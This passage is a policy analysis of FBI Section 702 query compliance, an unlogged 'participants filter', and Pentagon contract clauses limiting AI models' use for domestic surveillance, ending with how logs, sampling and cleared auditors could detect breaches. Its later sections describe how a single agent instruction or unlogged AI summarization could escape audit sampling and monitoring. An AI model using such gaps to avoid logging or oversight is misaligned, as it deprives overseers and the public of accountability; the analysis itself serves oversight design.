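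The FBI was slower to tighten its rules on justifying searches. From 2021, its staff had to write down a reason for a U.S. person query before reading any messages, but not before running the search. They could look at details such as senders and dates without giving a reason. In September 2023, the FBI began to require the reason before the search.

The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA), passed in April 2024, wrote most of these policies into law. It also added requirements that a supervisor or an FBI lawyer approve every U.S. person query in advance, except in an emergency, and that the Justice Department audit every query within 180 days. An official summary, *How the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) Strengthens Privacy*, describes the advance approval as coming from an attorney, which is stricter than the rule PCLOB sets out.

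The FBI's deputy director must approve searches for politicians and journalists, and a lawyer must approve searches for religious figures. The FBI must also notify congressional leaders when it searches with a term that identifies a member of Congress, unless the director waives the notice. Anyone involved in a violation loses access to raw FISA data while the FBI reviews it, according to *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026), an official fact sheet. Compliance also affects the bonuses and promotion prospects of field office leaders. An AI supplier could hardly impose penalties like these on a customer's employees.

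The table shows how the totals moved as the rules changed.

| Twelve months to 30 November | FBI U.S. person queries | Change on the year | Main new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | – | Senior approval for sensitive searches; yearly training |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Down 52% | Written reason before the search; lawyer's approval for all batches (both from September) |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Down 90% | RISAA's approvals and audits (from April) |
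| 2025 | 7,413 | Up 34% | Logging and prompts for a filtering tool |

The steepest fall in searches followed both the September 2023 changes and the new law, and neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has systematically studied the causes. The department suggested to PCLOB that paperwork, "audit fatigue" and fear of punishment may discourage analysts from searching. The board's staff worry that analysts are therefore skipping lawful searches that could reveal a threat. This concern is a fair reason not to treat every drop in the totals as a gain.

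The department has also heard anecdotally that some FBI staff read through Section 702 data by hand instead of searching it, which would be slow and leave no query to count. A language model could do the same reading quickly, also without leaving a query.

### The 35% rise and the periods behind it

According to PCLOB, FBI searches for Americans' data rose from 5,518 in the twelve months to November 2024 to 7,413 in the twelve months to November 2025. That is an increase of 34.3%. Nextgov/FCW reported in March 2026 that searches had risen by some 35% in 2025, but it dated the two totals "in December 2024" and "in November 2025", which sounds like a comparison of two months. The government's fact sheet gives the same totals but labels them as calendar years.

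For these totals, the FBI counts each distinct search term once, so a phone number that an analyst checked every week would add one to the year's total. An American with three email addresses could add three.

Batch queries may explain much of the rise. The FBI ran 673 queries in batches in the 2024 counting year and 3,486 in 2025, an increase of 2,813, while the overall total rose by only 1,895. If the two counts are comparable, queries outside batches fell. The FBI thinks the increase came from staff becoming more familiar with the batch rules and from more operational work, but it has not formally examined the reasons.

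The rise in sensitive searches deserves more attention than the overall rise. These searches use terms linked to political, religious or media organizations, or to prominent people in them, and their number rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI again attributed the increase to operational need and better knowledge of the rules. PCLOB, working from limited data, describes the number of violations among these searches as small. Without knowing whom the FBI searched for and why, outsiders can't tell whether the increase reflects more foreign threats to those organizations or more FBI interest in the organizations themselves.

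Only the FBI's searches have fallen since 2022. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together approved or used 4,684 U.S. person search terms in 2022 and 7,724 in 2025. Officials attribute most of the growth to NSA work on terrorism and on cyber threats to U.S. infrastructure.

### How the government arrives at 98.9%

*Section 702 by the Numbers*, dated 19 March 2026, gives a compliance rate of 98.9% for the FBI's U.S. person queries since the reform law, but does not state the exact period. Another official figure is 98.5% for April to November 2024. In an October 2025 review, the Justice Department's inspector general reported 98.66% for April 2024 to April 2025. The inspector general's figure was 99.3% when counting only whether searches met the three tests and ignoring procedural lapses.

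Justice Department lawyers produce these rates by reviewing the FBI's logs every week. They see each search term, the written reason for the search, the date and the analyst's name. Seven FBI auditors separately check the same searches. Before the law, the department reviewed samples from selected field offices, and some smaller offices went four years between reviews. Auditing every search is an improvement, but it makes the new rates hard to compare with earlier ones. In one six-month sample, from December 2023 to May 2024, 5.29% of all FBI queries broke the rules. Without one analyst's mistakes, the figure would have been 1.61%.

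The full audit covers only searches that the FBI has identified as U.S. person queries. If an analyst wrongly treats an American as a foreigner, the audit may miss the search, leaving it to be found only through a sample. The audit also takes place after the searches are run. The reform law ordered a study of near-real-time monitoring, and in May 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence concluded that the FBI lacked the resources to build it within a year.

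### The filter whose searches went unrecorded

In August 2024, Justice Department auditors reviewing a field office noticed a function called the participants filter, which the FBI had been using since 2014. It worked on the results of an earlier search. For example, if an analyst had searched for a foreign target in Lisbon, the filter listed the people who had been in touch with the target, and the drop-down version showed how often each appeared. If she clicked on the target's cousin in Denver, she saw the cousin's messages.

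The FBI had treated filtering results by participant as sorting. In February 2025, the Justice Department decided that choosing a participant was a new query, because the system ran another search with that person's account as the term. If the person was an American, the analyst needed a written reason and, since the reform law, advance approval. The filter required neither and kept no record of each use, so nobody had counted or audited those searches. The auditors noticed the problem more than six years after Congress first required a record of every U.S. person query term.

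The FBI switched the filter off that month, and the FISA Court described the problem in an opinion of 18 March 2025. ODNI (2025) published a redacted version of the opinion on 12 September, just within the 180-day deadline. Later in 2025 the FBI turned the filter back on with the prompts and logs it had lacked. According to an account of the board staff's findings on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), using the filter now counts as several separate queries.

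PCLOB considers the past risk to privacy minimal because, with rare exceptions, the filter could show analysts only messages that their first search had already returned. The Justice Department thought that "most, but not necessarily all" of the filtered searches would have met the tests if the first search did. Its investigation found no positive evidence that analysts had used the filter for improper searches of Americans.

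Those points are reasonable but not conclusive. The rules on U.S. person queries exist because an analyst who singles out an American learns more about that person than one who scrolls past the name in a long list. A lawful search for the Lisbon target does not justify reading everything the Denver cousin wrote. The lack of evidence of misuse proves little when the software kept no record of who clicked on whom.

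The FBI read a common word so that some searches fell outside the rules, as the NSA had done with "archived". An AI assistant offers many more ways to do this, because a user can ask it to group, rank or summarize messages by person without calling any of these a search.

### What unlogged searches could do to the rate

An illustrative calculation shows how much the missing records could matter. At the official compliance rate of 98.9%, about 82 of the 7,413 queries logged for 2025 would be violations.

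If analysts made another 20,000 searches with tools that logged nothing, and 90% of those followed the rules, there would be 2,000 more violations, for a total of 2,082 among 27,413 searches. The 20,000 and 90% figures are invented. Overall compliance would fall to about 92.4%, and there would be roughly 25 times as many violations as the official rate implies.

Other assumptions give milder results. With 5,000 unlogged searches and the same 90% compliance rate for them, overall compliance would be about 95.3%. If unlogged searches followed the rules as often as logged ones, the overall rate would stay at 98.9%, though there would still be more violations in total. Compliance may be lower without logs, because analysts are not prompted to think about the tests and have no supervisor to persuade. But the Justice Department may be right that most filtered searches were sound. No one can tell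 from the data which assumption is correct, because the FBI cannot reconstruct how often its staff used the filter.

### The secret opinion of March 2026

The FISA Court addressed the subject again on 17 March 2026, in an opinion that the government has kept classified. *Senators, rights groups say Trump administration breaking law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the judge objected to tools that let analysts filter messages in ways that should have counted as searches for Americans. According to the Brennan Center, relying on reports in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, the FBI had been using another tool similar to the participants filter, seemingly with the Justice Department's approval. The NSA and the CIA reportedly had such tools too.

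If that is right, the 2025 totals for all three agencies are incomplete. Demand Progress, a campaign group, said the government "didn't even manage to preserve an audit trail". The American Prospect (2026), citing talking points that the administration sent to members of Congress, reported that the court ordered the agencies to rebuild the tools to follow the rules on U.S. person queries. The court still renewed the programme's authorization for another year.

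The public has been unable to check any of this. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for the opinion to be released within 15 days, by mid-May, in a letter published with *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Senator Wyden's office. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, had promised to meet the legal deadline of 13 September, but it passed without publication, as Baratta (2026) reported at the time in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*. On 26 October Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff accused the administration of breaking the law by withholding the opinion. EPIC sued for its release on 24 November. It is unclear whether the government has appealed against the ruling.

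### Has the FBI improved?

The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in October 2025 that the FBI no longer seemed to be making the widespread improper searches that were common a few years earlier. The board's staff agreed and credited the new approvals and audits. The FISA Court wrote in March 2025 that the FBI "seems to be improving". All three had seen evidence that is not public.

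The Brennan Center answers that the reported increase in compliance "cannot be taken at face value", because the audits missed every search made through the filter. Goitein accepts that the known rate of violations has fallen, but points out that the inspector general thought it much too early to say the pattern was over.

The official view seems right about ordinary logged searches. Advance approval and a full audit give analysts strong reasons to be careful, and several reviews have produced similar rates. The Brennan Center has the better argument about the overall rate, because an audit of logged searches does not cover searches that the software never logged. Timing also limits both favourable reviews. The inspector general reported before the March 2026 opinion. The board's staff published two weeks after it, but they assessed the procedures that the court had approved in 2025 and discussed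 only the first filter.

The Justice Department's reported role in the later tools may be the most serious part of the dispute. Its auditors found the first filter and made the FBI fix it, so oversight worked as Congress intended, though late. If the department then approved a similar tool without the required checks, a supplier could not safely treat the department's audits as proof that the agencies were following the rules. Publishing the opinion would show whether the department had misread the rules or had known that the searches would go unrecorded.

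## Writing the limit: what the clauses permit and forbid

The Pentagon's contracts for AI models on classified networks are mostly secret. The public has a phrase from Anthropic's usage policy, a few sentences OpenAI chose to publish, press reports about Google's terms, and some heavily redacted paperwork the news site The Intercept obtained by suing the government. Any reading of these fragments is provisional, because a definition or an exception elsewhere in a contract can change what a sentence means.

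### The wordings on record

When Anthropic sued the government in March 2026, it said its usage policy ruled out "surveillance of Americans en masse" (Wittes, 2026, *The Situation*). The company wanted this limit to apply even where the law allows such surveillance.

Benjamin Wittes, who edits the legal site Lawfare, supports the lawsuit but finds the phrase "mass surveillance" hard to apply, because US surveillance law has no such category. Cameras at the Pentagon's door that compare every visitor's face with pictures of known terrorists would be mass surveillance in ordinary speech, and they are legal. If analysis counts as well as collection, the phrase might even cover analyzing vaccination records or mapping where Americans live in an area the military is thinking about bombing.

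The Pentagon wants no limits on its use of AI beyond the law. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials in an AI strategy memorandum to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The department must also use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", as quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government contracts, points out that this second instruction seems to cover refusals and filters as well as contract terms (Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*).

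OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's standard with conditions. Its agreement, signed on 27 February, lets the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) use its models "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI published an extract the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The extract requires any handling of private information in intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and department directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. It also rules out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information as consistent with these authorities". It allows use for domestic law enforcement only where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police, and other laws permit it.

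After protests from users and from employees at several AI companies, OpenAI announced two more sentences on 2 March. The first begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and forbids the department to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the department "understands" this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of those people, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

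It is unclear whether anyone signed the addition. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Scoop* reported that the two sides had agreed on the language but not formally signed it. A Pentagon official discussed the new wording with Axios, so the department evidently knew of it and did not object. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes a contract amendment dated 27 February, too early to include the addition. In September an OpenAI spokesman told The Intercept that the "signed agreement" reflects a ban on mass domestic surveillance, but he did not quote the March sentences.

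Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has released the full contract. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's lawyer confirmed a document with a clause on "minimal refusal rates" as the signed version and later called it a draft. OpenAI probably has some signed limit on surveillance, but nobody outside the two parties can confirm that it uses the March wording.

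Google's terms seem weaker. In April it amended its contract to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. An anonymous source cited in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* said the parties had agreed to keep the models out of domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". If that condition applies to surveillance too, the Pentagon could comply by having an officer supervise it. In any case, Android Authority reported that Google can only recommend such restrictions and the government need not follow them.

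Elon Musk's company xAI also agreed to allow its models to be used for any lawful purpose, according to Fortune (2026), but no text of its classified agreement is public. Toh and Mullins (2026) conclude in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the deals the Pentagon made after its break with Anthropic appear to give it more control over how it uses the models.

### "Unconstrained" and "private information"

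OpenAI's best argument for its February clause is that it requires a foreign intelligence purpose. An intelligence officer who wanted to read the private messages of marchers in Ohio would have no such purpose, so the clause would forbid reading them, whatever "unconstrained" means.

Beyond that, the clause forbids little. Almost every government surveillance programme has some constraint. Even the NSA's bulk collection of phone records operated under a court order, so a lawyer could fairly call it constrained. The words "as consistent with these authorities" weaken the clause further, because those authorities have allowed very large programmes. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, points out that Executive Order 12333 was the basis for CO-TRAVELER, Dishfire and SOMALGET, which collected data on millions of people.

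The phrase "private information" leaves another gap. Axios explained that it would not have covered location, web browsing and financial data that the Pentagon bought from brokers. OpenAI's national security chief, Katrina Mulligan, seems to have believed that the law closed this gap. When someone on X asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon obtain or analyze commercially available data at scale, she replied that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this".

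That was wrong, at least on the Pentagon's own view of the law. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* cites a declassified 2022 intelligence report that describes such purchases, including by the Defense Department. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept that OpenAI might understand its contract differently from the Pentagon. When a contract relies on the word "lawful", such a difference can remove most of the protection the company thought it had negotiated.

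OpenAI also said its contract made explicit that mass domestic surveillance falls outside lawful use, but the words "mass domestic surveillance" do not appear in the February extract.

### "Intentionally", "deliberate" and "consistent with applicable laws"

The March addition is an improvement because it covers purchased data and applies to domestic surveillance in general, without the words "mass" or "unconstrained".

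OpenAI could also make a good argument that the addition forbids some lawful conduct. The Pentagon believes that it can legally buy Americans' data. If the March sentences banned only what the law already bans, then on the Pentagon's view the reference to purchased data would have no effect, and courts generally avoid interpretations that make part of a contract meaningless. The phrase "the Department understands" is odd, since drafters would normally write that the clause prohibits something. But if the department signed that wording, it would have trouble later denying that this was its understanding.

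The Pentagon's lawyers would start with the phrase "consistent with applicable laws", which Tillipman notes could either limit the ban or merely reinforce it. Given the rest of the published language, she thinks it refers back to legal authorities that the Pentagon interprets. On that reading, a use that the Pentagon's lawyers consider legal would not breach the clause.

They could also argue about "surveillance". Laperruque explains that the government has long maintained that surveillance means collecting data, not searching data it already has. Brad Carson, a former Army general counsel, doubts that the Pentagon would consider it surveillance if a language model built dossiers on private citizens. (Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.) The published text doesn't define "tracking" or "monitoring" either. A lawyer could say that both mean following someone over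 time, so a single question about who visited a clinic last Tuesday is neither. OpenAI's best answer is that the clause refers to the "use" of purchased data, and an agency uses data when it analyzes them.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" pose a harder problem. Laperruque cites US Special Operations Command's purchase of location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were Americans, the military would have obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without intending to track any of them. In 2013 James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate that the NSA did "not wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans, a few months before Edward Snowden's documents showed that it routinely did.

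It is sensible to include a word like "intentionally", because few people would call it a breach if a soldier asked for a summary of a captured phone and an American's number turned up. But a contract could handle such accidents by requiring the department to mask, delete or report the information. As written, the exemption seems to cover any output about Americans that the department describes as a by-product, even when everyone expected it. Tillipman warns that without a definition or controls on such outputs, "intentionally" may nullify the whole prohibition.

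The addition also protects only "U.S. persons and nationals", which leaves out foreign students and others in the country on visas.

### Which agencies the exclusion covers

OpenAI announced a further limit on 2 March, saying the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services. The company has not published any contract language that excludes them. Carson told The Intercept that he did not believe the exclusion was in the contract, because it would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence work, including on the war with Iran.

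The exclusion might also be easy to reverse. OpenAI wrote that serving those agencies would require "a new agreement", but its chief executive, Sam Altman, described "a follow-on modification" to the existing contract. The parties had already modified that contract more than once. Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA if the right safeguards were in place.

Even if the exclusion is binding, it has gaps. Laperruque asks what happens on joint task forces that include intelligence staff, and whether the NSA could ask another part of the department to run a request for it. The Army, Navy and Air Force have intelligence branches, which may or may not count as "agencies". OpenAI also has a contract with US Cyber Command, as the journalist Jack Poulson reported. Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency, but it has traditionally shared a commander with the NSA.

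Still, this could be the most enforceable of OpenAI's limits. A list of excluded offices would let an auditor detect many breaches from log-in records without working out what any analyst intended.

### Does the contract fix today's laws in place?

A contract that relies on existing law restricts no more than that law does, and the law can change. OpenAI says it addressed this by citing surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so that the department must meet current standards even if Congress or the Pentagon later loosens them.

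The published text supports this claim for only one document, Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which it cites with the date 25 January 2023. It gives no such date for the surveillance authorities. "FISA Act of 1978" is the law's name, and nobody thinks OpenAI meant the statute as it stood in 1978, thirty years before Section 702 was added. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), Tillipman found "limited support" for the claim in the extract. Language that OpenAI has not published could settle the matter, for example by incorporating each law as in effect on a stated date.

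Without such language, the Pentagon probably has the better argument on surveillance, because "applicable law" ordinarily means the law in force when someone acts. The date on the weapons directive may even count against OpenAI, since it suggests that the drafters knew how to specify a version and did so only once.

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. OpenAI could argue that its contract still holds the Pentagon to the 2023 version, but that would not limit surveillance. Section 702 also ended that month. If an executive order replaces it, a contract fixed in February 2026 would not automatically permit whatever the new order allows.

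Tying the contract to the law as it stood at signing could also weaken privacy protections. The Supreme Court decided *Chatrie*, which protects phone location records, four months after OpenAI signed. The Pentagon must obey that ruling anyway, but if the contract covered only the law as of February, OpenAI might have no contractual claim when the Pentagon violated the ruling. A better clause would require the Pentagon to follow the stricter of the old and new rules.

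Even that would not stop the government from secretly reinterpreting an unchanged law, as it did for Stellar Wind.

### Three test cases

Suppose an Army command preparing to send troops to a city of 900,000 people buys the residents' phone location data and has a model write a threat assessment of each person. Anthropic's wording would forbid this, unless "surveillance" means only collecting data. "Any lawful use" would allow it if the government is right that it needs no warrant to buy the data, though *Chatrie* has made that view easier to challenge.

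OpenAI's February clause would probably allow it too. The command could say that purchased data are not "private information", and that protecting troops needs no foreign intelligence purpose because it is not an intelligence activity. The March addition should forbid it, because the command is deliberately examining Americans with commercially acquired data.

**Summaries of incidentally collected messages.** The NSA gives a military command 400 messages to and from a foreign target in Lisbon, including forty from Americans. An analyst asks a model to summarize the whole file. "Any lawful use" and the February clause allow this if the command has a foreign intelligence purpose and follows its minimization rules. The March addition probably allows it too, because the Americans' messages were collected along with the target's. Excluding the NSA as a user wouldn't prevent this, because the NSA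 only supplied the messages.

If the analyst then asks what the target's cousin in Denver has been writing about, most people would call that deliberate monitoring, though the government would probably call it a query.

Under Anthropic's wording, the answer depends on scale. A summary that covers one cousin is not "en masse". But Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025, and if each had written to three different Americans, summaries of all their messages would cover more than a million people. Anthropic's wording gives no number at which lawful intelligence work becomes mass surveillance.

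Suppose a counterintelligence unit gives a model the travel, phone and bank records of five million Americans and asks it to find people working for a foreign government. Assume 50 of the five million are agents, and the model finds 90% of them but wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag 45 agents and about 5,000 innocent people, so more than 99% of its list would be innocent.

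The difference between the wordings is least clear in this case. The unit has a defined foreign intelligence purpose, so the February clause probably allows the scan if the unit obtained the records lawfully. Under the March addition, the Pentagon would say it was deliberately looking for foreign agents and only incidentally examining everyone else. OpenAI could reply that the unit chose to load five million Americans' records, and that an American working for a foreign government is still a U.S. person. OpenAI's argument would be much stronger once the unit began looking into the 5,000 people by name.

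Anthropic's phrase doesn't settle the matter either, because it leaves unclear whether a person counts as surveilled when the model scans her records but doesn't report on her. Scanning five million people's records looks like mass surveillance, but the model would report on only about 5,000 of those people.

| Wording | City profiles from purchased data | Summaries of incidentally collected messages | Scan of millions for foreign agents |
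|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: no surveillance "en masse" | Forbidden, unless only collection counts | Allowed for a few people; unclear for many | Unclear |
| "Any lawful use" | Allowed on the government's view of the law | Allowed under minimization rules | Allowed if the records are lawfully held |
| OpenAI, 28 February | Probably allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| OpenAI, with the 2 March addition | Probably forbidden | Probably allowed; questions about a chosen American disputed | Unclear |
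| Google, as reported | Allowed; Google may object | Allowed | Allowed; Google may object |

### Government terms that override a vendor's limits

Whether a usage policy binds an agency depends on how the agency buys the model. Tillipman explains in Washington Technology that in an ordinary commercial purchase, the vendor's standard terms, including its usage policy, are the starting point. But the Pentagon made its 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each, through "other transactions", which are flexible agreements outside the main procurement rules. A usage policy applies in these agreements only if the parties write it in.

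In his January memorandum, Hegseth told Pentagon officials what to negotiate. The memorandum does not change signed contracts or force companies to agree, but it makes OpenAI's reading of the March addition harder to believe. Officials had been ordered to accept no limits beyond the law, yet they agreed to this one within days, perhaps because they thought it forbade nothing lawful. They may instead have made an exception to calm a public dispute.

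The June presidential memorandum requires national security agencies generally to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that their personnel depend on. As far as the law permits, agency heads must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The memorandum also bars AI from "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", but this ban doesn't cover authorized, lawful surveillance. A written promise like OpenAI's could be compatible with these rules because it doesn't give the company any power to block a request, while filters run by the vendor are more likely to conflict with them.

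Civilian agencies came close to a stricter rule in March 2026, when the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, drafted a clause giving agencies an irrevocable licence to use AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose". The law firm Baker Botts said the clause would have taken precedence over vendors' conflicting terms. Another firm, WSGR, concluded that usage limits in those terms would probably have no effect. The clause would also have barred vendors' guardrails from blocking lawful government tasks, although it would not have required vendors to retrain their models (Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*).

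Industry objected, and the GSA's June revision dropped the broad licence. The revision would let agencies use a model only for the purposes and scope of work in each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The GSA took comments on this version until August. It would not govern the Pentagon's other transactions, but the same approach would be useful in them. If a contract lists what an agency may do, such as sorting benefit claims, and the agency profiles the claimants' neighbours, the vendor only has to show that profiling them was not on the list, without proving that it is "surveillance".

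### What a clause must specify for a breach to be provable

Pentagon contracts often cover too many tasks to list them all, so a vendor would still need to ban some uses outright. To prove that an agency had broken a ban, the vendor would need evidence that does not depend on the agency's account of its own intentions.

The parties must first settle which activities and data the ban covers. Wittes suggests limiting "surveillance" to the covert acquisition of bulk data on Americans without a warrant or other legal process. His definition would cover more than communications, including satellite images, without accidentally banning studies of disease or the economy. But it would allow all three test cases, because in each one the agency obtains the data before it uses the model. Wittes thinks Anthropic should not try to regulate how the government handles data it has lawfully acquired. That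 would be reasonable for a company selling interception equipment, but a language model adds to surveillance mostly by processing data the government already has.

A clause could instead limit what the model produces. For example, it could forbid the department from generating profiles of more than 50 people in the United States in any 30 days, where a profile links an identifiable person to places, contacts, finances or beliefs. The ban would apply whatever the department's purpose, and whether it had bought, intercepted or borrowed the data. It would exempt people named in a court order and routine records on the department's own staff. "Identifiable" would have to include anyone the department could identify through an advertising ID.

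The number 50 is arbitrary, and any threshold gives an agency a reason to stop just below it. The clause would have to count profiles across all users, or ten offices could make 49 each. It would also have to specify whether a record counts when the model scans it but reports nothing. Even if only outputs counted, the search for foreign agents would still breach the clause once the model had profiled the 5,045 people it flagged. These choices are awkward to negotiate, but a count of profiles is much easier to prove than an officer's intent.

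The clause must also list the offices it binds, including joint task forces and anyone who runs requests on behalf of an excluded agency. Any intermediary contractor must pass the ban on to the next party.

Finally, someone has to decide disputes. Tillipman observes that while a use is under way, the government is usually the first and often the only party to interpret the contract, and that a contractor's formal dispute may take months or years. The parties could name an arbitrator with a security clearance and suspend the disputed use until the arbitrator rules. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, objects to putting military rules and policies in a private company's hands, and his objection would be reasonable if a vendor could halt an overseas operation by filing a complaint. To avoid that, the suspension could apply only to profiles of people in the United States, with an exception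 for imminent threats to life. The department would have to report any use of the exception by the next business day. The FISA Court imposed much the same arrangement on the NSA in March 2009.

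## Finding out about a breach: audit rights, logs and security clearances

Suppose an Army command has accepted a clause that forbids it to profile more than 50 people in the United States in any 30 days. Enforcing that limit requires someone to count the profiles. An audit right helps only if the records of use are complete and the auditor has access to them. The auditor must also know enough about the work to judge what a request was for, be independent of the people being audited, and be free to report any findings. Vendors of ordinary business software often have audit rights, which they use mainly to check that customers have paid for every user. On a classified network, the agency being audited controls most of what the auditor would need.

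### Keeping a complete log

A full log records every request and answer, with the time, the user's account and any attached documents. An AI company that runs the model in its own cloud can record all this automatically. But if analysts work through a contractor's platform, the platform may send everyone's requests under one shared account, and the AI company can't tell whether 10,000 requests came from one analyst or a thousand. An auditor would then also need the contractor's log and a way to match its entries to the AI company's.

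Agents complicate the record further. An agent is a program that uses a model to work through a task in many steps, so one instruction can produce hundreds of requests. Most of these requests look harmless on their own, so the log has to link them to the original instruction.

An agency that runs its own copy of the model on an isolated network decides whether to keep a log. Without a log, an auditor would have the same problem as the Justice Department lawyers who could not count the FBI's searches through the participants filter.

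A complete log also creates a privacy problem. If analysts paste intercepted emails into their requests, the log becomes another store of Americans' messages, and minimization rules may require the agency to delete them after some years. The parties could delete the text on schedule and keep the user accounts, times and totals for longer. An auditor could still show that a command had made 900 profiles, but not who was profiled.

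The volume of prompts also makes them hard to review. DefenseScoop (2026) quotes figures of more than 1.3 million users and tens of millions of prompts in five months for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work. If the total was 30 million prompts, that is about 200,000 a day. Ten reviewers spending two minutes on each prompt could read 2,400 in an eight-hour day, or 1.2% of them.

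If a unit spread a prohibited project over 200 prompts, a random sample of 1.2% of all prompts would have a 91% chance of including at least one of them, though the reviewer would still have to recognize it. If the unit instead gave an agent a single instruction, the chance would fall to 1.2%, even if the agent went on to profile 10,000 marchers. Reviewers would do better to start with the requests that produced the most text about the most people, and automated monitoring could help find those requests. Classified networks probably carry less traffic than GenAI.mil, but their totals are not public.

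### What a log can and cannot show

Suppose an Army intelligence unit's account uploads 212 documents one morning and asks for a page on each person named in them, and the model returns 340 pages. From the log, an auditor can see the exact request, which account sent it and how much the model returned. She can also check whether the account did the same thing the next day. This information would be enough to settle some disputes. If a contract excludes the NSA, for example, any request from an NSA account is a breach.

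She can't see how the unit got the documents. A table of phone locations looks the same whether the unit bought it from a broker or obtained it with a warrant. Under a contract that permits any lawful use, whether there was a breach may depend on that difference.

It is also hard to tell whom the data is about. People seldom mention their citizenship in emails. A Denver area code suggests that someone is American but doesn't prove it, and a file sorted by advertising ID has no names in it.

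The log ends when the answer appears on the analyst's screen, so it doesn't show whether the unit later deletes the 340 pages or sends them to a police department.

An agency could fill most of these gaps with labels. Each file would list its source, the legal authority for holding it and the person's nationality if known. Each request would have a case number, and the case file would record what the agency did with the answer. But the agency's own staff would write the labels, so the auditor would be relying partly on the people she was checking. She could catch some false labels by comparing them with purchase orders or court orders, if the agency gave her access to those records.

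### Who may read the log

A vendor's auditor needs a security clearance to read a classified log, which the government grants after investigating her background. She must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know". Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classified information, defines need to know as a finding within the executive branch that someone needs particular information to assist in a "lawful and authorized governmental function".

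Even with a security clearance, a vendor's auditor may not be entitled to see classified files just to check whether an agency has followed the company's policy. A vendor that wants to audit should therefore have the contract include auditing in the work it is hired to do and commit the agency to granting access. Agency officials would probably still decide which files the auditor could open.

Compartments narrow the auditor's access further. Some intelligence and defence programmes have their own access lists, and a top secret clearance alone doesn't put anyone on them. An auditor could review all of a command's ordinary use without learning that a compartmented programme on the same network had its own workspace. Officials who wanted to hide a surveillance project would probably put it in a compartment. During Stellar Wind, the White House kept the legal opinion behind the programme even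 from the NSA's lawyers. A vendor could ask for a total of all requests, including compartmented ones, so that it at least knew what share its auditor had not seen.

These rules also weaken the auditor's independence, because the agency can end her access by deciding that she no longer needs it. Her employer has a conflict of interest, since it wants the contract renewed. Hiring an outside firm would help with that conflict, but the agency could still end the firm's access because its staff would need the same clearances.

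### Whom the auditor may tell

If she does find 900 profiles, her nondisclosure agreement still bars her from discussing classified details with anyone who lacks a clearance and a need to know, which may include the vendor's chief executive and most of its lawyers. If she tells them anyway, she could lose her clearance and her job, and in a serious case be prosecuted. Companies that do classified work must have some cleared senior managers, so she could usually talk to one of them. But if the programme is compartmented, those managers may not have access to it either.

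The parties could solve part of this in advance. Classified contracts already come with a form that specifies what the contractor must protect. The form could state that the existence of a breach, its date and the number of people affected are unclassified. The auditor could then tell her company that the command had exceeded its limit by 850 profiles in March, without describing the operation. The agency might object that even a number can sometimes help an adversary, which is true, but a count of people profiled inside the United States would reveal little about any foreign target.

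Without such a term, she can go to an inspector general or, through a procedure set by law, to the congressional intelligence committees. These channels exist mainly for reports of illegality, waste and abuse. If the command broke the vendor's limit without breaking the law, an inspector general could reasonably treat her report as a contract dispute.

### OpenAI's claim to verify its own limits

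OpenAI wrote in its February statement that its cloud-only deployment would let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, partly by running and updating its own classifiers. It added that engineers with security clearances would help the government and that safety researchers with clearances would be "in the loop".

Running the model in the cloud can help OpenAI detect a breach. If every request passes through software that OpenAI runs, the company could notice a command for thousands of profiles, which it could not do if it had handed over a copy of the weights.

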